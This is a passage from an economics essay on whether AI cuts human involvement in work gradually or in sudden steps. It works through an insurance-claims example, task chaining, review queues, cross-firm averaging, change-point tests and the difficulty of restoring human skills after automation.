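Even within the O\*NET data, progress can look fast or slow depending on the measure. The length of task that frontier models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months, but success on tasks of a fixed length rose by only 8 to 11 percentage points over a year. When success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small rise in success corresponds to a large increase in task length. Mertens and colleagues prefer the success rate for this reason.

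The results are weaker evidence about individual jobs. A flat curve shows that a task's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it, but AI could still improve suddenly at individual tasks. If a new model suddenly learned to reconcile accounts and its successor learned to draft contracts, the average over thousands of tasks would still rise smoothly. The scenarios also contained all the necessary information, and the answers were at most 700 words long, so nobody had to open files or follow up with a colleague. The newest models date from August 2025, so the data can't show whether progress has sped up since.

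Cost is another reason to expect gradual change. Li and colleagues argue that the last few percentage points of accuracy are the most expensive, so a firm often does best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Suppose the insurer pays $100,000 a year for a task. An AI system could do 80% of it for $20,000, 90% for $40,000 or 99% for $150,000. The table shows the cost of the AI plus the remaining labor as the price of AI falls.

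| Price of AI | 80% automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | **$40,000** | $50,000 | $151,000 |
| A quarter of today's | $25,000 | **$20,000** | $38,500 |
| A twentieth of today's | $21,000 | $12,000 | **$8,500** |

The cheapest option moves from 80% to 90% to 99%. If there were a full range of options in between, the human share would shrink gradually.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 420 tasks, across 263 occupations, that computer vision could help with. They estimated the cost of accuracy by training vision models with different amounts of data and computing power, and surveyed 3,778 experts about the accuracy each task requires. For firms acting alone, automation would save money on work that accounts for about 11% of the wages paid for these tasks, and most of that automation would be partial.

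Their model also allows human involvement to fall in steps. A firm that develops its own system must pay a fixed cost, so it automates nothing until the savings exceed that cost, and then automates a large part of the task at once. When one supplier spreads the fixed cost over many customers, firms that adopt typically automate most of the task. Most firms now buy language models this way. The estimates cover only computer vision, and they describe a firm's best choice at a given price, not what firms did over time.

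Some decisions may always need a person. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) divides a manager's time per employee into routine coordination, which AI can shrink, and consequential decisions, which it can't. Suppose each employee takes up 10% of a manager's time, so a manager can supervise 10 people. If AI can reduce this to no less than 2%, a manager can supervise at most 50. A firm with 1,000 employees would go from 100 managers toward a minimum of 20, quickly at first and then more slowly. Farach assumes the minimum time per employee rather than measuring it, so the actual minimum could be much lower.

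### Reasons to expect steps

If an insurer spends $15 to handle a claim by hand, it saves nothing by using an AI system that costs $16 per claim, including checks. Once that cost falls to $14, the insurer saves money by using the system for every claim, so a small fall in price can move all the work at once. This argument is strongest when the claims are similar. If some are easier to automate than others, the insurer would switch the easy ones first and the harder ones later.

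Many arrangements that govern human work also change on a particular date. Suppose an insurer has a one-year contract for 20 outside support staff, and AI gradually reduces the number it needs to 12 over the year. The insurer pays for 20 until the contract ends, and then for 12. Permissions work the same way. Auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users on a single day, although the models had been improving for months.

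Tasks that depend on each other may also have to change together. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on a theory that the economist Michael Kremer named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The theory describes jobs in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of every task, so one bad task spoils the rest. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most, but not all, of the steps in a recipe.

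Gans and Goldfarb assume a worker has a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. This changes how much the firm would gain by automating the others, so the firm can't decide on each task separately. They conclude that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles even if the machines improve smoothly. Steady gains in the O\*NET ratings are therefore compatible with sudden changes inside firms.

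Working hours may not fall even when AI's share of the tasks jumps. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a lawyer who no longer has to review documents but works as long as before, spending the freed time on strategy.

Learning can have a similar effect. According to *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper, people get better at one task by doing related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks changes output very little, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks has a larger effect, because workers no longer need the practice.

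### Three steps and one check

The clearest reason to expect human involvement to fall in steps is that people have to check the AI's work. Suppose a handler processes a claim by reading the receipts, applying the policy and then calculating the payment, and each task takes 10 minutes. AI can do any of these tasks, but the handler needs six minutes to check the result before the next one begins. If AI does all three in a row, the handler checks only the final result, which takes six minutes instead of the 18 needed for three separate checks.

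| Steps done by AI | Human minutes | Saved by the latest change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | |
| Receipts | 6 + 10 + 10 = 26 | 4 |
| Receipts and payment | 6 + 10 + 6 = 22 | 4 |
| All three | 6 | 16 |

The insurer automates one more step with each change, but the last change saves four times as much time as either of the others because it removes the 10 minutes of manual work in the middle and one of the two checks. A final check on three steps could well take longer than a check on one. Even if it took 12 minutes, the last change would save 10 minutes.

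Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, develop this idea into a general model. They call a run of AI steps with a single check at the end a chain. A chain saves checks but is more likely to fail, because every step in it has to succeed. If AI completes each step with probability q and the worker repeats the request until the result is right, a chain of k steps with a six-minute check takes an average of

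6 / q<sup>k</sup> minutes

of human time. The next table applies this formula to the insurer's three steps and picks the arrangement that takes the handler least time.

| AI's success rate on each step | Best arrangement | Human minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | All three by hand | 30.0 |
| 55% | AI does two adjacent steps, with one check | 29.8 |
| 62% | AI does all three, with one check | 25.2 |
| 80% | The same | 11.7 |
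| 90% | The same | 8.2 |
| 100% | The same | 6.0 |

As the success rate rises from 50% to 62%, AI goes from doing none of the steps to doing all of them, but human time falls by only a sixth. Between 62% and 100%, human time falls by another three-quarters, although AI does the same steps throughout. Human hours therefore decline smoothly, slowly at first and then faster, while the number of steps that AI performs rises in two jumps.

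A firm that minimizes human time switches arrangements when the old and new ones require the same amount of it. At that point, the rate at which human hours fall can change abruptly, but the hours themselves don't jump. Demirer and colleagues find the same for costs, and show that the benefit of further improvements in AI usually jumps at these points.

A sudden drop in hours requires another cause. A new model might suddenly master the middle step, as in the first table. Or the insurer might delay reorganizing until AI succeeds at 90% of steps, and human time would then drop directly from 30 minutes to about eight. Such delays are probably common, because reorganizing takes effort and firms don't constantly recalculate the best arrangement. Over the long run, firms minimize wage costs rather than hours, so they might also replace a few expert hours with more hours of cheaper checking.

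A chain can include a step that people do better. In an example by Demirer and colleagues, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time, and a person would do that step faster. The whole sequence takes 35.4 units of human time if the person does the middle step, but 15.6 if AI chains all three, because a person no longer has to do the slow first step, at which AI is reliable. The order of the steps also matters. In another example, a firm uses no AI if easy and hard steps alternate, but automates the two easy steps if they are next to each other.

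Demirer and colleagues looked for chains, or runs of consecutive tasks done with AI, in data on Claude conversations from early 2025, which they matched to O\*NET tasks. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so they had a language model put them in order. The average chain was 1.45 tasks long, more than chance would produce. In a second dataset, of business processes whose order practitioners had recorded, the average was 1.16. After controls for the type of work, a task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task next to it did.

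These are correlations, and neighboring tasks may resemble each other in ways the controls miss. An average of 1.45 also means long chains were rare, so chaining can't have caused many large drops in labor by early 2025. Coding agents now work for much longer without a check, so the average is probably higher today.

### Review queues near capacity

Queues can turn a small change in workload into a large change in how people work. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI drafts and does some cases by hand. They use a standard formula from queueing theory:

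average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average handling time

Here ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, and c² measures how much handling times vary. If a case takes 10 minutes on average and c² is 1, the average wait is 40 minutes when the team is 80% busy, 90 minutes at 90%, and over three hours at 95%. AI can increase c² because most drafts need only a quick review but a few contain errors that take hours to fix. Waits can then grow even though the average case takes less time.

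Longer waits can reduce human involvement indirectly, by changing how people review. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when a queue builds up, reviewers' best response is to check only the riskier drafts and spend less time on each. A team whose workload gradually approaches its limit could therefore cut back sharply on review within a few weeks. The decline in substantive review at the software company that He and colleagues studied fits this account, though it's not clear that congestion was the cause.

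AI can also help an overloaded team keep up with its work. Suppose a larger insurer receives 110 claims a day that take 30 minutes each, or 55 hours of work, and its handlers can work 50 hours. An AI-assisted claim takes 20 minutes, including the expected time for fixing errors. The backlog stops growing once about 27% of claims use AI. At 25% the work still takes 50.4 hours a day, and at 30% it takes 49.5. If an AI-assisted claim took 30 minutes or more, the backlog would keep growing however many claims used AI.

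Bartolucci and Vivo don't estimate these quantities for any real workplace, and they treat the whole team as one reviewer. Managers can also call in extra staff before a queue grows too long. The model shows how a sudden change could arise, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### How sudden changes add up to a smooth curve

Steps at individual firms can disappear in an industry average. Suppose 100 insurers of equal size each automate the middle stage of their claims. Human time drops from 22 minutes to six in a single week at each insurer, but the insurers automate at different times over a year and a half.

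| End of quarter | Insurers that have switched | Average human minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 21.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 50 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 80 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 95 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 100 | 6.0 |

The average falls along a smooth curve that no single insurer followed. Demirer and colleagues derive a similar result for the whole economy. In their model, each firm uses AI and labor in fixed proportions, and the overall mix shifts because more firms find AI worth using. They point out that one can't infer from the total what happened inside the firms.

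The industry average falls gradually only if firms switch at different times. If 80 of the insurers buy their software from the same supplier, and that supplier changes a default setting on one day, the average will drop that day. This becomes more likely as firms rely more on a few AI suppliers.

Researchers can find the hidden steps by lining up the records by each firm's own switching date before averaging them. Week zero is then the week of the switch at every insurer, and the drop from 22 minutes to six is easy to see. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this with individual workers in the call center, which let them see productivity jump in the first month.

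### Data that would settle the question

Quarterly figures are too coarse to show whether human time fell gradually or in a single step, but weekly logs would show the difference. If the insurer's human time falls from 22 minutes to 6 during the second quarter, the averages for the first three quarters are 22, 14 and 6, whether the drop happens overnight in the middle of the quarter or steadily from its first day to its last.

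Definitions also have to stay fixed, or a new way of counting will look like a step in human involvement. If a definition has to change, a firm can count both ways for a few months, much as Anthropic did when it reran old conversations through its previous classifier.

With a year or more of weekly figures, a firm can use a change-point test, a statistical method for finding the date at which a series changed. One simple version fits the equation

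minutes per claim = a + b × week + d × (1 after the change, 0 before) + s × (weeks since the change, 0 before)

In this equation, b is the original trend, d is the size of the step and s is the change in slope. If d and s are both close to zero, the trend was gradual. When the date of the step is unknown, analysts fit the equation for every possible week and keep the week that fits best. This makes false alarms more likely, because 50 possible dates give random fluctuations 50 chances to look like a step. The threshold for evidence must therefore be higher than for a date chosen in advance. The test must also account for the tendency of busy weeks to follow other busy weeks.

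The equation has four unknown numbers besides the date, so it can fit any four points perfectly. Google's four figures on AI-written code therefore can't show which shape is right.

A test can show when human involvement changed but not why, so the firm also needs a dated list of changes to models, permissions, contracts and staffing. If it knows when a team made one of these changes, it can test for a shift at that date, preferably by comparing the team with one that made the same change later.

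Labor, decisions and headcount need separate series because one event can affect them at different times. Suppose the insurer lets its agent approve larger payments from March 1. The human share of decisions falls that day. Handlers' hours fall over the next two months, as they finish old claims and adjust to the new routine. Headcount falls in October, when someone resigns and the insurer doesn't replace them. All three series are accurate, but decisions fall in a step, hours fall gradually, and headcount falls late enough that the drop might seem unrelated to AI. Gans would also collect data on the quality of the tasks people keep, how intensely they work, and vacancies for new specialist jobs.

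### Whether lost involvement can be restored

Firms can restore permissions quickly. The insurer could require handlers to approve every payment starting tomorrow, but their approval would be only formal, without substantive review, unless they had enough time and still knew how to judge a claim.

The first obstacle is time. In the original example, the insurer needed five handlers before it had the agent and three afterward. If it switched the agent off, its 1,000 claims a month would again take 500 hours, but three handlers can work only 360, so a backlog would grow by 140 hours a month. If hiring and training two more people took four months, the backlog would reach 560 hours, or 1,120 claims. Five handlers can work 600 hours a month, which would leave 100 for the backlog, so clearing it would take almost six more months. Recovery would take about ten months in total, even if everyone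 worked as fast as they did before the insurer had the agent.

They probably wouldn't be that fast. At the call center, new staff without AI took months to get up to speed. Turnover also erodes skills even if nobody forgets anything, because replacements may never have settled a claim alone. If 19% of the staff leave each year, as at C.H. Robinson in 2025, and departures are spread evenly, only 53% of the people who once did the work by hand remain after three years and 35% after five.

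It's less clear how quickly people lose a skill they stop using. The call center's staff did not get slower during outages, but they had used the tool for only a few months and still answered every customer. Handlers who see only unusual claims can go years without practicing on ordinary ones. *Workflows and Automation* gives a reason to expect more loss when AI takes over a whole cluster of tasks, because people then stop practicing all of them.

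Firms sometimes reverse course, as Klarna and some of the companies in Gartner's survey did when they hired support staff again. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, a step never returns to people as AI becomes more reliable, so reversals need another explanation, such as a firm that overestimated its AI or ignored the cost of the AI's mistakes. These reversals came within a few years of the cuts, when many experienced workers were presumably still available, so they are not good evidence that a firm could rehire after ten years.

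Keeping some manual work takes much less work than rebuilding the ability later. Suppose the insurer's handlers settled a random 5% of the agent's claims by hand, or 40 a month. Each claim would take 22.5 minutes instead of the 2.25 they already spend on checking, adding 13.5 hours to the 270 they work now, an increase of 5%. This manual work would keep the three handlers in practice and let new ones learn on easy claims, but the insurer would still be two people short if the agent failed.
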